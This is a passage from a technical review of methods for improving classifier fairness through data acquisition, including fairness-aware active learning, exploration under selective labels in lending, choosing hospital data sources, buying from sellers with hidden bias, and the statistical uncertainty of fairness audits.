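| Random | 0.729 / 0.200 / 0.232 | 0.829 / 0.059 / 0.244 | 0.819 / 0.029 / 0.166 |
| Entropy | 0.732 / 0.189 / 0.193 | 0.841 / 0.086 / 0.181 | 0.827 / 0.032 / 0.108 |
| EPIG | 0.727 / 0.193 / 0.212 | 0.838 / 0.073 / 0.238 | 0.827 / 0.026 / 0.154 |
| FairBED, β = 1 | 0.708 / 0.124 / 0.183 | 0.801 / 0.042 / 0.230 | 0.798 / 0.019 / 0.166 |
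| FairBED, β = 10 | 0.673 / 0.083 / 0.138 | 0.741 / 0.033 / 0.171 | 0.717 / 0.014 / 0.120 |

FairBED reduced reliance on group in all three datasets. On the artificial data, two other types of model trained on the same labels also relied less on group. Ordinary acquisition didn't do this, and on the census data it increased reliance.

For demographic parity, though, entropy sampling is the better choice on the real data. On the graduation data, it left a smaller gap than FairBED with β = 10 and was 11 points more accurate. On the census data, FairBED's gap was smaller by 0.01, but its accuracy was 10 points lower.

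Hedman and colleagues also compare FairBED with random labelling at equal accuracy and find that FairBED lowers reliance on group by up to 17 percent on the artificial data, 26 percent on the census data and 33 percent on graduation. But FairBED needs more labels to reach that accuracy, so the buyer pays more for the reduction. The data it collects are also a poor basis for an audit, because FairBED avoids the observations that would reveal a real link between group and outcome.

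### Weighting uncertainty by group performance

A much simpler way to bring fairness into active learning is to multiply each candidate's entropy by a weight for the candidate's group. Danaee and colleagues tested this in their work on outlining a structure in synthetic brain scans. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one and 0 when they don't overlap. Group g has the standardised score

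z_g = (average Dice overall − average Dice in group g) / standard deviation

and its weight is exp(z_g) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all groups. If two equally large groups average 0.90 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10, their z scores are −0.5 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The model then asks for a scan from the better-off group only if that scan's entropy is more than 2.7 times as high.

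Starting with 10 labelled scans and adding four per round, the weighted method lowered the disparity between groups to 0.018 when the groups differed strongly, compared with 0.069 for entropy averaged over the whole scan. The reduction was 75 percent in this case and 86 percent when the groups differed only slightly. But whole-scan entropy was the least fair method tested. Entropy measured only around the structure, without group weights, came close to the weighted version on a score that combines accuracy and fairness. Random selection often gave more accurate outlines, especially in the early rounds.

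The weights are easy to compute, but they come from scans the model has already trained on. A model that had memorised those scans would perform about equally well on each group's scans, even if it performed much worse on new scans from one group.

### Outcomes seen only after acceptance

Sometimes nobody can buy the missing label. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If it rejected most past applicants from one group, it has few repayment records for that group, and a classifier trained on the bank's records may keep rejecting applicants from that group.

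The missing outcomes also make some fairness gaps impossible to measure. Suppose a bank accepts 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 80 of them repay. The bank's true positive rate, the share of good borrowers it accepted, is 1 if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid and 80/180, or 0.44, if all of them would have. The bank can still calculate demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness in terms of everyone's outcomes, including unobserved ones.

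To learn more, the bank has to accept some people it would otherwise reject. Accepting everyone for a while would provide complete data but would be expensive. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) uses an example in which a good loan earns 200 and a bad one loses 500. If 600 of 1,000 applicants would repay, lending to all of them would lose 80,000. Bad loans can also harm the borrowers.

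Keswani and colleagues therefore explore a little in every round and cap the share of accepted applicants who turn out to be bad risks. Their method divides applicants into those whose type the bank has observed often enough and those whose type it has not. It applies the current classifier to the first kind, with a stricter cap, and accepts a limited number of the second kind as an experiment:

number explored = number accepted by the classifier × (α − α₁) / (1 − α)

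Here α is the overall cap and α₁ is the stricter one. With α = 0.15, α₁ = 0.10 and 850 applicants accepted by the classifier, the bank can explore 50 more. Even if all 50 default, at most 85 + 50 = 135 of the 900 loans are bad, or 15 percent.

The bank can pick these 50 applicants at random, favour those with better scores or take account of group membership. Keswani and colleagues' fair version is meant to select groups in proportion to their share of the unexplored applicants. Their formula multiplies each applicant's weight by that share. This would favour large groups twice if applied to individuals, because those groups already have more applicants to draw from. The bank could achieve the stated aim by first drawing a group in proportion to its share and then drawing an applicant from that group.

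The paper proves that the method respects the cap with high probability, that results for each group do not get noticeably worse from round to round, and that the classifier eventually does almost as well as the best one that satisfies the cap. The proofs require at least as many applicants per round as there are possible combinations of features. Ten features with five values each give nearly ten million combinations, so the guarantees apply only to very coarse data unless the bank groups similar applicants together.

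The main experiment used income above $50,000 as a proxy for creditworthiness among about 251,000 Californians. The researchers hid the outcomes of rejected people and ran 40 rounds with a cap of 0.15. The table gives average revenue per round in thousands, the share of bad loans, and the difference in true positive rates between Black and white applicants.

| Method | Revenue | Bad loans | Difference |
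|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, no fairness measures | 71.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Exploration, with fairness measures | 74.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Fairness constraint, no exploration | 71.1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Some chance of acceptance for everyone | 44.9 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Unbiased representation learned first | −17.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Training on everyone's outcomes (ideal) | 75.7 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Combining exploration with fairness measures left roughly half the difference that a fairness constraint alone did. Whether it also raised revenue is unclear, because the standard errors are around 12. The method with the smallest difference lost money because it accepted many bad risks in the early rounds. Even the ideal classifier left a difference of 0.12, so complete outcome data alone would not have made lending equal.

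On German Credit, exploration had almost no effect. With fairness measures, it earned 8.8 thousand per round, compared with 8.7 thousand for the fairness constraint without exploration, and both left a difference of 0.06. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and the researchers drew 500 of them afresh for each round, so the same applicants appeared repeatedly.

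## Adding whole datasets from other sources

Some buyers can choose only among whole datasets, such as other hospitals' records or a broker's loan data, whereas Slice Tuner assumes they can order examples from a chosen group. With 11 candidate hospitals, there are 2,048 possible combinations, including adding none. *Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing* (2025) avoids trying every combination by grouping datasets by institution, so that a result from one dataset also informs the estimates for others from the same institution. It aims to improve performance and has no separate fairness goal.

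Adding a source reduces sampling error but can introduce distribution shift, a difference between the population the training data come from and the one the classifier will serve. Suppose the true death rate among a hospital's older patients is 10 percent, and the hospital estimates it by pooling its records with another hospital's. The last column below gives the typical (root mean square) error of the estimate.

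| Own patients | Patients added | Death rate among added patients | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | – | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 300 | 8% | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 300 | 6% | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | None | – | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 8% | 1.6 points |

The same outside source helps the hospital with 100 patients and harms the one with 1,000, because more data reduces sampling error but not the error from the distribution shift between hospitals. Minority groups in a hospital's data are usually small, so they could gain the most from outside records, even where the majority gains nothing, but only if the other hospital's patients from those groups are similar enough.

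### How a second hospital can create a shortcut

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effect of adding a second hospital's data to a model's training set. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one neural network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on new images from both collections. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups: images with and without the disease at each hospital. These groups are not demographic, but the mechanism can affect demographic groups too.

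Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), even though half of the test data came from that hospital. When they kept the size of the training set fixed, the share rose to 51 percent.

They attribute the losses to a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect a real connection. Pneumonia appears in 6.8 percent of the images in the MIMIC collection but only 1.3 percent of those in NIH. Within either collection, an image's origin gives no information about the patient's lungs. In the combined data, an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia, so a network can reduce its training error by recognising the hospital. This shortcut raises accuracy for MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, but lowers accuracy for MIMIC patients without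 it and NIH patients with it.

Accuracy followed this pattern in 37 of the 47 failures. Networks can also recognise an image's source very easily. A network given an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the centre of an image could tell MIMIC and a collection called CheXpert from the other two with 99.6 percent accuracy.

Pooling also changes how common the disease is in the training data, which may explain some of the losses. Adding all of NIH to MIMIC reduces the overall share of pneumonia images from 6.8 to 5.1 percent, which could make a network less likely to diagnose pneumonia at either hospital, even if it learned no shortcut. Compton and colleagues found that adding a collection generally did more harm when the disease was rarer in that collection, which fits both the shortcut explanation and this one.

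Their remedy also acts on both causes. They removed healthy images from the dataset with the lower disease rate until the two rates were equal. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would discard about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding data had caused a loss, but it beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the other 61 comparisons, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded so much data.

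Using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease leads to demographic disparities when hospitals serve different populations. If most Black patients in the data come from a hospital where a disease is rare, a network that relies on the hospital will miss the disease more often in Black patients than in others.

### Adding sources in sequence or in a fixed mixture

An experiment that enlarges a training set while keeping its mix of sources constant can hide the harm done by a bad source. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) compares this way of adding data with the more common practice of using up one source before adding data from the next.

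Let δ measure how far a dataset is from the test population, and suppose for simplicity that the distance of a combined dataset is the weighted average of its parts. If the owner has n₁ examples from its own source and adds others until it has n, then

δ(training data) = (n₁/n) δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) δ₂

Adding 12,000 outside examples at a distance of 0.5 from the test population to 4,000 local examples at 0.1 raises the average distance, weighted by number of examples, from 0.10 to 0.40. Real distance measures do not average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that for a broad family of them, the distance cannot fall if the new source is farther from the test population than the combined data is by a large enough margin. A larger distance raises an upper bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

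They tested the idea on US census data, predicting income in South Dakota. In the sequential version, they trained on up to 4,000 records from South Dakota and then added 12,000 from California. In four of five types of model, adding the California data was followed by a fall of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on South Dakotans, and of 2.3 to 3.5 points for the worst-off racial group. The exception was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In the mixture version, the data were always 75 percent Californian, and accuracy rose steadily as the total grew from 4,000 to 16,000 records.

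Both versions end with the same 16,000 people, so their final accuracies should be about the same. The paper prints different ones, but the higher accuracies exceed the lower by almost exactly the drops in the sequential version, so they probably come from training on the 4,000 South Dakotans alone. The mixture's curve rises because it starts lower, with only 1,000 South Dakotans and 3,000 Californians. An owner who saw only that curve would conclude that adding more of this data helps, but stopping at 4,000 South Dakotans gave a better classifier for South Dakota.

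California's data did help when Shen and colleagues tested on people from both states. The accuracy of logistic regression rose from 76.8 percent with 4,000 examples to 78.4 percent with 16,000. An owner therefore has to decide where the classifier will be used before judging a source. The best addition for South Dakota was data from the same state in later years, but data from Louisiana were almost as good, so geographic distance is a poor guide.

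The added data did not significantly change the disparity between racial groups in either version, because the smallest groups in the test data had too few people for a stable estimate.

### Choosing a hospital by similarity

Shen and colleagues also looked for a way to judge a source before training on it. They used eICU, a database of intensive-care stays, and trained models to predict death at the 12 hospitals with the most patients. To compare two hospitals, they trained a classifier to tell which of the two a record came from. Its average score is near 0.5 if the hospitals are alike and near 1 if they are easy to distinguish. Scores based on 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on 2,000, so a small sample from a seller could be enough to judge its data.

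The score predicted how badly a model trained at one hospital would do at another, but only weakly, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in the hospitals' demographics or death rates had no significant correlation with performance. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, from 0.842 to 0.855. Adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The text attributes both results to the "worst" hospitals, evidently a misprint.)

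The effects on racial disparities were inconsistent. Here the disparity is the difference in accuracy between the best-off and worst-off racial groups.

| Target hospital | Disparity before | After adding the three most similar | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 0.329 | 0.050 | 0.583 to 0.833 |
| 199 | 0.198 | 0.448 | 0.750 to 0.500 |

These numbers come from very few people. Hospital 199's patients are 96 percent white, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients, and one different prediction would change the measured accuracy for that group by 14 points. The table is therefore weak evidence on whether similarity helps or harms minority patients.

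### Choosing a hospital for one group of patients

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) focused on minority patients in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. For each of the 12 eICU hospitals, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group among the first hospital's patients. They also tried adding only the other hospital's patients from the group they wanted to help.

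Adding a source that improved overall accuracy could still lower accuracy for one group. At hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy for Black and white patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, even adding more of the hospital's own data sometimes reduced accuracy for minority patients.

Tan and colleagues then tested choosing the source with the highest share of patients from the target group, the most such patients, or the patients from that group most similar to the target hospital's. With logistic regression and a method based on decision trees, none of these criteria had a statistically significant relationship with the group's gain. With an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in time order, all three had a significant relationship with the gain for Black patients, but not for the other groups. Tan and colleagues conclude that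 these criteria are unreliable.

That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each test of similarity covered one target hospital and only about a dozen sources. With so few points, a correlation of −0.30, like the one Shen and colleagues found across all pairs of hospitals, would usually not be statistically significant.

Tan and colleagues repeated the work on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources. This gave nine combinations, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. When they added emergency patients to the urgent data, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for Asian patients and 1.8 points for Black patients, but rose by 1.6 points for those recorded as "Other". The urgent data included only 12 Asian and 17 Black patients, so these changes may be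 noise. Another table lists the same changes under different groups, but its column headings appear to be shifted by one place.

### Mean discrepancy

Since the group's numbers did not predict its gains, Tan and colleagues looked at how often the model predicts a positive outcome for the group. For a classifier f and a set D of n people,

Disc(f, D) = |Σ (ŷ − y)| / n

where ŷ is the prediction and y the recorded label, both 0 or 1. This mean discrepancy is the absolute difference between the share of people predicted positive and the share who are positive.

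The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, a rule called the triangle inequality. Each |ŷ − y| is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so

|Σ (ŷ − y)| / n ≤ Σ |ŷ − y| / n = 1 − accuracy

and therefore accuracy ≤ 1 − Disc. In the résumé-screening table, the program accepts 30 of 100 women although 40 are suitable, so the discrepancy is 0.10 and its accuracy on women cannot exceed 90 percent. It is actually 78 percent, because 6 wrong acceptances cancel 6 of the 16 wrong rejections in the discrepancy but still count as mistakes.

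A low discrepancy does not guarantee good predictions. If the program rejected all 40 suitable women and accepted 40 of the 60 unsuitable ones, the discrepancy would be zero, but the program's accuracy would be 20 percent.

Tan and colleagues found that discrepancy and accuracy were strongly related, and that sources which reduced a minority group's discrepancy tended to raise its accuracy. This relationship is partly arithmetic. Most intensive-care patients survive, so if a model rarely predicts death, its mistakes are mainly missed deaths. When all the mistakes are of one kind, the discrepancy equals the error rate, so reducing one reduces the other.

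Their selection rule adds the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy:

i* = the source i that makes Disc(f trained with i, D) − Disc(f trained without i, D) smallest

Here D contains the target hospital's test patients from the group. To apply the rule, the buyer must obtain every source, train a model with each one, and compare the models on labelled patients. A buyer with those models and patients can calculate each model's accuracy or fairness gap directly, so the rule saves no data or training. It may help explain why a source helped or failed, but the buyer can't use it to choose sources before purchase.

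It also doesn't aim for demographic parity. In the résumé-screening example, removing both groups' discrepancies would still leave the −0.20 gap that comes from their base rates.

### Choosing a source or calibrating the model

Calibration corrects a model's probabilities after training so that, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a probability of 0.3 are positive. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with a corrected one without reversing the order of any two people. They fitted the correction to 200 patients from the same sources as the training data.

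The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group. The first figure in each cell is without calibration and the second is with it.

| Source | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

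Tan and colleagues write that combining data addition with calibration gives the highest best-case results and better worst-case results. Their figures support the worst-case claim only for white patients. With the worst source, calibration increased the loss for Black patients and nearly quadrupled it for patients recorded as "Other". The best-case claim also does not hold for Black patients. This may be because the 200 calibration patients were mostly white, so the correction suited white patients best.

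The paper also concludes that choosing a good source matters more than calibration, because the best source without calibration usually beat the worst source with it. Comparing the best source with the worst favours source choice. A hospital choosing between the two remedies would need to compare adding a source it could realistically pick with calibrating its existing model. The best source was also identified in hindsight. If none of 12 sources had any effect, but random error typically moved each measured change by 2.5 points, the best of them would still appear to gain about 4 points on average.

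### Buying from sellers whose bias is hidden

A buyer in a commercial data market usually cannot train on a source before paying for it. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes work on drawing from several sources to reach a desired mix of groups, but a dataset with the right mix can still contain biased labels. *Surviving in Diverse Biases* (Gao, Wang et al., 2024) presents FAIRDA, a framework for buying from sellers whose bias is unknown. The buyer has a monetary budget B, and each seller charges per record and supplies a random sample of whatever size the buyer orders.

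The buyer tests its current classifier on each sample. It favours sellers whose samples produce a high error rate, which suggests that the data differ from what the buyer already has. It also favours those with a small fairness gap. Relying on the error rate is risky, however, because wrong labels raise it too. If a classifier correctly classifies 80 percent of a seller's records, and the seller flips a fifth of the labels at random, the error rate rises from 20 to 32 percent and the data look more valuable.

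FAIRDA has two algorithms for spending the budget. KDA explores first and then exploits what it has learned:

1. Buy a small sample from every seller, large enough to estimate its error rate and fairness gap.
2. Use the estimates to predict the effect of buying more from each seller.
3. Find the purchase with the highest predicted accuracy value whose predicted gap stays below a limit and whose cost fits the remaining budget.

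Each seller's sample needs roughly (z × s / ε)² records, where ε is the tolerated error, s is the standard deviation of the quantity being estimated and z depends on the required confidence. With ε = 0.1, s = 0.3 and z = 3.5, that is about 110 records. Sampling five sellers at a price of 1 per record would cost 550, more than half of a budget of 1,000.

The other algorithm, RDA, is a bandit that explores and exploits at the same time. It keeps a probability distribution for each seller's chance of supplying a useful record, draws one value from each distribution, and buys a small batch from the seller with the highest draw. It then updates that seller's distribution with the number of useful records in the batch. RDA gives older results less weight because every purchase changes the classifier.

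The printed definition of "useful" looks wrong for fairness. If the classifier accepts a larger share of suitable men than of suitable women, RDA rewards the seller for each suitable man it rejects. Training on these men teaches the classifier to accept more men like them, which tends to widen the gap, although Gao and colleagues argue that such men weaken the link between being male and being accepted. Tae and colleagues' decomposition suggests that the useful examples are suitable women instead.

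Gao and colleagues tested both algorithms on an artificial market of five sellers, made from the Adult dataset by adding different amounts of sex bias and replacing 10 to 20 percent of the labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then the equalized odds gap.

| Method | Budget 1,000 | Budget 5,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on each seller | 0.604 / 0.179 | 0.741 / 0.102 | 0.770 / 0.050 |
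| KDA without the fairness terms | 0.727 / 0.133 | 0.771 / 0.035 | 0.782 / 0.070 |
| KDA | 0.728 / 0.030 | 0.774 / 0.020 | 0.776 / 0.012 |
| RDA without the fairness terms | 0.695 / 0.250 | 0.775 / 0.027 | 0.784 / 0.055 |
| RDA | 0.759 / 0.094 | 0.777 / 0.026 | 0.778 / 0.022 |

KDA had the smallest gap at every budget, and its advantage was greatest at small budgets. With a budget of 5,000, the fairness terms made little difference to either algorithm. The paper reports an improvement of at least 25 percent for KDA at that budget, which is less than one percentage point. It gives no error ranges, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

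KDA did less well when sellers' datasets overlapped, because it estimates each seller's value separately. With half of the data shared, its gap was 0.060, compared with 0.022 for RDA. RDA is slower because it retrains the classifier after every batch. With the larger of two neural networks, it took 505 seconds and KDA took 8.

Fairness was also unusually easy to achieve in this market. Before creating the sellers, Gao and colleagues added a copy of every record with the person's sex reversed, and they drew the test data from this enlarged set. Men and women in the test data therefore had essentially the same base rate, so accuracy and demographic parity did not conflict as they do in the original Adult data.

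### Filtering out harmful sources

An owner who already has data from many sources can instead look for sources to leave out. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) does this, assuming that more than half of the sources are reliable. The others may contain anything, including deliberately falsified labels.

FLEA compares every pair of sources and adds up three differences:

- discrepancy, the most that any classifier's error rate could differ between the two sources
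- disparity, the most that any classifier's demographic parity gap could differ
- disbalance, the difference in the protected group's share of the records

It estimates disparity by training a single classifier to predict group membership in one source and the opposite group in the other. If the classifier can do both, its predictions favour one group in the first source and the other group in the second.

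Suppose three of five sources are reliable and differ from one another by 0.05. The two corrupted sources differ from the reliable ones by 0.60 but from each other by only 0.02. FLEA scores each source by its third-smallest difference, counting the zero difference from itself. Each reliable source scores 0.05 because two others are similar to it, while each corrupted source scores 0.60 because only one other is. FLEA then trains on the three sources with the lowest scores.

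Iofinova and colleagues prove that, with enough data per source, error rates and demographic parity gaps measured on the remaining data are close to their true values, apart from an error that grows with the differences among the reliable sources. No method can offer this protection once the sources are merged into a single file, so an owner should record where each example came from.

The experiments combined FLEA with training that penalises unfairness. The table gives the largest demographic parity gap across 11 tests, ten with different corruptions and one with none.

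| Data | Unreliable sources | Train on everything | FLEA | Train on reliable sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, split into 5 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Census data, 51 US sources | 20 | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Census data, 51 US sources | 25 | 0.261 | 0.058 | 0.004 |

FLEA performed almost as well as if it had known which sources were reliable, until nearly half of them were corrupted. It trains two classifiers for each pair of sources, or 2,550 for 51 sources, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sources. Its proof covers only demographic parity.

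A more serious limitation for improving fairness is that FLEA treats the majority of sources as reliable. If most hospitals' records share a bias, FLEA will keep them and may discard the records of a hospital without it. The disbalance term also penalizes sources with an unusual mix of groups. In the eICU data, more than half of hospital 443's patients are Black, compared with about 1 percent at hospital 338, and this gap alone adds 0.51 to the difference FLEA computes between them. An owner who wants more records from Black patients would have to drop that term and lose the proof that relies on it.

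## Whether a measured improvement is real

A measured fairness gap contains sampling error, which can be large when a group has few test cases. Suppose a classifier accepts 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, with n₁ and n₀ test cases from the two groups. The gap's standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = √(0.30 × 0.70 / n₁ + 0.20 × 0.80 / n₀)

With 100 cases per group, the standard error of the gap is about 6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −2 to 22 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point requires 3,700 cases from each group.

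Extra test cases from the larger group barely reduce the standard error. With 10,000 cases from the group with the 30 percent rate and 100 from the other, it is still 4 points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore sets its sample-size requirement for the smaller group. The requirement is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε requires four times as many people.

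Equal opportunity is harder to measure than demographic parity because it uses only people with positive labels. In the résumé-screening table, the demographic parity gap of −0.26 has a standard error of 6.8 points. The equal opportunity gap of −0.20 is computed from only 40 women and 60 men and has a standard error of 9.3 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 4,000 suitable people from each group, which means labelling about 10,000 women and 6,700 men. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) also found equal opportunity less stable than demographic parity when predicting people's occupations, and recommends comparing selection rates when data are scarce. Selection rates also require no labels, but they cannot show whether the classifier recognises suitable people equally well in both groups.

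A change in the gap can be measured more precisely than the gap if both classifiers are tested on the same people, because only predictions that differ between the classifiers affect the measured change. Suppose the test sample includes 100 women, and the retrained classifier accepts 15 whom the original rejected, rejects 5 whom the original accepted, and makes the same decisions for men. The gap narrows by 10 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample, the standard error would be nearly 10 points.

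Retraining adds another source of random variation. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained models on random parts of small samples from three datasets. The highest and lowest gaps in selection rates were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. Those extremes come from hundreds of thousands of models, so two retrainings would usually differ much less. Even so, comparing one classifier trained before a purchase with one trained after it cannot separate the effect of the new data from random variation in retraining. A buyer should retrain several times with and without the new data and compare the averages.

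### Choosing the best result

Picking the batch with the largest measured improvement exaggerates its benefit. If ten batches have no effect on the gap and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best batch will appear to narrow the gap by 1.5 points on average. With 100 such batches, the best will appear to narrow it by 2.5 points on average.

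The winning batch was chosen partly because its measurement error was favourable, and measuring it again on the same data would repeat that error. Fresh test data have a new error, which is as likely to be unfavourable as favourable, so the final measurement must come from data that did not guide selection. DataSift, for example, keeps a batch only if the measured gap does not widen, so its validation gap can shrink even if every batch is useless. A test set is no longer independent once a buyer uses it to compare five methods and reports the best.

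Hays and colleagues deal with a related problem, which is when to stop searching. US law can hold a firm liable for refusing a policy that serves its business equally well with less disparate impact, but it does not specify how long the firm must look for one. In their procedure, a firm keeps retraining, considers only models that are accurate enough, and records the smallest gap measured so far, g. After t models, the expected gain from training one more is at most

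g × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The expression in square brackets is an upper bound on the chance that the next model will beat the current best. It holds at every t simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the firm can check it after each model. With g = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the expected gain from one more model is 0.7 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The firm stops when the bound on the gain falls below the gain that would justify the cost of training. This bound is cautious, since the actual gain per model in the experiments had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

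Hays and colleagues assume that the same random procedure produces every model, and that choosing the best result so far exaggerates it at least as much as choosing the best after one more model would. Repeatedly adding a random batch to the same starting data could meet the first condition. DataSift and Falcon do not meet it, because each result influences which data they add next. The bound covers only the gain from further searching, so measuring the chosen model's fairness gap still requires a fresh test set.

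### Drawing conclusions from a limited test

Outside auditors may also have to limit how often they query a classifier. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the auditor submit one person from each group and receive only the difference between the two predictions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference over random pairs equals the demographic parity gap, but using random pairs takes no fewer queries than ordinary sampling. To reduce the number of queries, the method assumes that the classifier belongs to a known class, such as linear models. The auditor keeps a list of the answer patterns that such a classifier could produce and asks only about pairs on which the remaining patterns disagree. For a given class, the number of queries then grows at most roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

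After 1,000 queries on COMPAS, German Credit and a student dataset, this method generally had a smaller error than direct sampling. With a linear classifier on COMPAS, the error was about 0.00002. This error measures how closely the auditor estimated the gap among the people in the dataset. COMPAS contains only a few thousand people, so the uncertainty about the gap in the wider population is far larger. An owner who can easily run the classifier on everyone in the test set has little use for the method.

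A gap can be acceptable without being exactly zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether the gap exceeds a limit set in advance, and certifies a violation only if a lower confidence bound on the gap is above that limit. For the measured gap of 10 points and a limit of 5, an approximate 95 percent lower bound is about zero with 100 cases per group, which is too low to certify a violation. With 3,700 cases per group, the bound is 8.4 points, which is high enough.

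Failing to certify a violation does not establish fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a classifier as fair if the confidence interval for its gap contains zero. By that rule, the classifier in the example would pass with 100 cases per group and fail with 3,700, which gives owners a reason to test on few people. To show that a purchase worked, a buyer should instead require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance.

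Taking uncertainty into account can change what an owner does next. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) compares acting on the measured gap alone with a rule that also uses the width of the confidence interval and the number of positive cases in the smaller group. In simulated cases that required no action, using the gap alone caused false alarms 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the second rule. In 38 audits of benchmark data, the gap alone led to a recommendation of mitigation in 32, while the second rule recommended mitigation in 8 and collecting more data in 20. The right decisions for those audits are unknown, so only the simulations show that the second rule is more accurate. An owner advised to collect more data should spend part of the budget on test cases, because new training examples do not make the gap easier to measure.

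### When the recorded labels are biased

A larger test set does not help if its labels are systematically wrong. Li and colleagues define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the quantity of interest, where the mismatch differs between groups. It can arise from recording the wrong thing. For example, a US healthcare algorithm used past spending to represent medical need and underestimated the needs of Black patients. It can also come from faulty measurement, such as pulse oximeters that missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, or from the prejudices of human annotators. Label bias cannot be detected from the recorded data alone, because it exists only relative to what the label is supposed to represent.

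Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing labels: random sampling, uncertainty sampling, FAL, and two versions of sampling from the worse-off group. They trained every classifier on biased labels, then tested it against both the biased labels and a set of reference labels. In the Adult dataset, about a third of men but only a tenth of women have a high recorded income. They made the reference labels by relabeling randomly chosen low-income women as high-income until the two rates matched. Each run began with five women and five men and acquired up to 200 labels, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

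Measured against the recorded labels, FAL was at first more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as it acquired more labels. Against the reference labels, it was less accurate for women from the start, and the gap grew. A method that used the recorded labels to identify the worse-off group and sample from it would therefore have acquired men's records. Uncertainty sampling appeared to be the fairest of the five methods on the recorded labels but was the least fair on the reference labels. The same reversal occurred with the offensive tweets described earlier.

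The size of the effect depends on how the researchers built the tests. In the Adult dataset, a classifier that reproduced the recorded labels perfectly would identify all the men who are positive under the reference labels, but only about 30 percent of the women who are. Learning the recorded labels better was therefore almost certain to widen the true gap. For the tweets, the researchers deliberately chose a worst case by using labels from the annotators with the largest disparities. The experiments show that measured and true fairness can move in opposite directions, but not how often this happens in practice.

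Equal opportunity can mislead when records are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 women are suitable, but the records list only 40 as suitable. The classifier accepts 80 percent of suitable men, whose records are correct.

| Women accepted | Before | After buying data |
|---|---|---|
| Of 40 recorded as suitable | 24 | 30 |
| Of 20 suitable but recorded as unsuitable | 12 | 2 |
| Measured equal opportunity gap | −0.20 | −0.05 |
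| True equal opportunity gap | −0.20 | −0.27 |

Training on the new data made the classifier reproduce the mistakes in the records. Rejecting the 20 misrecorded women counts as correct, so the measured gap shrinks even though the classifier accepts fewer suitable women.

The measured gap can even close without any change in decisions. Where true outcomes are known only for accepted people and labels for everyone else are guesses, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives

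measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × (real positives / recorded positives)

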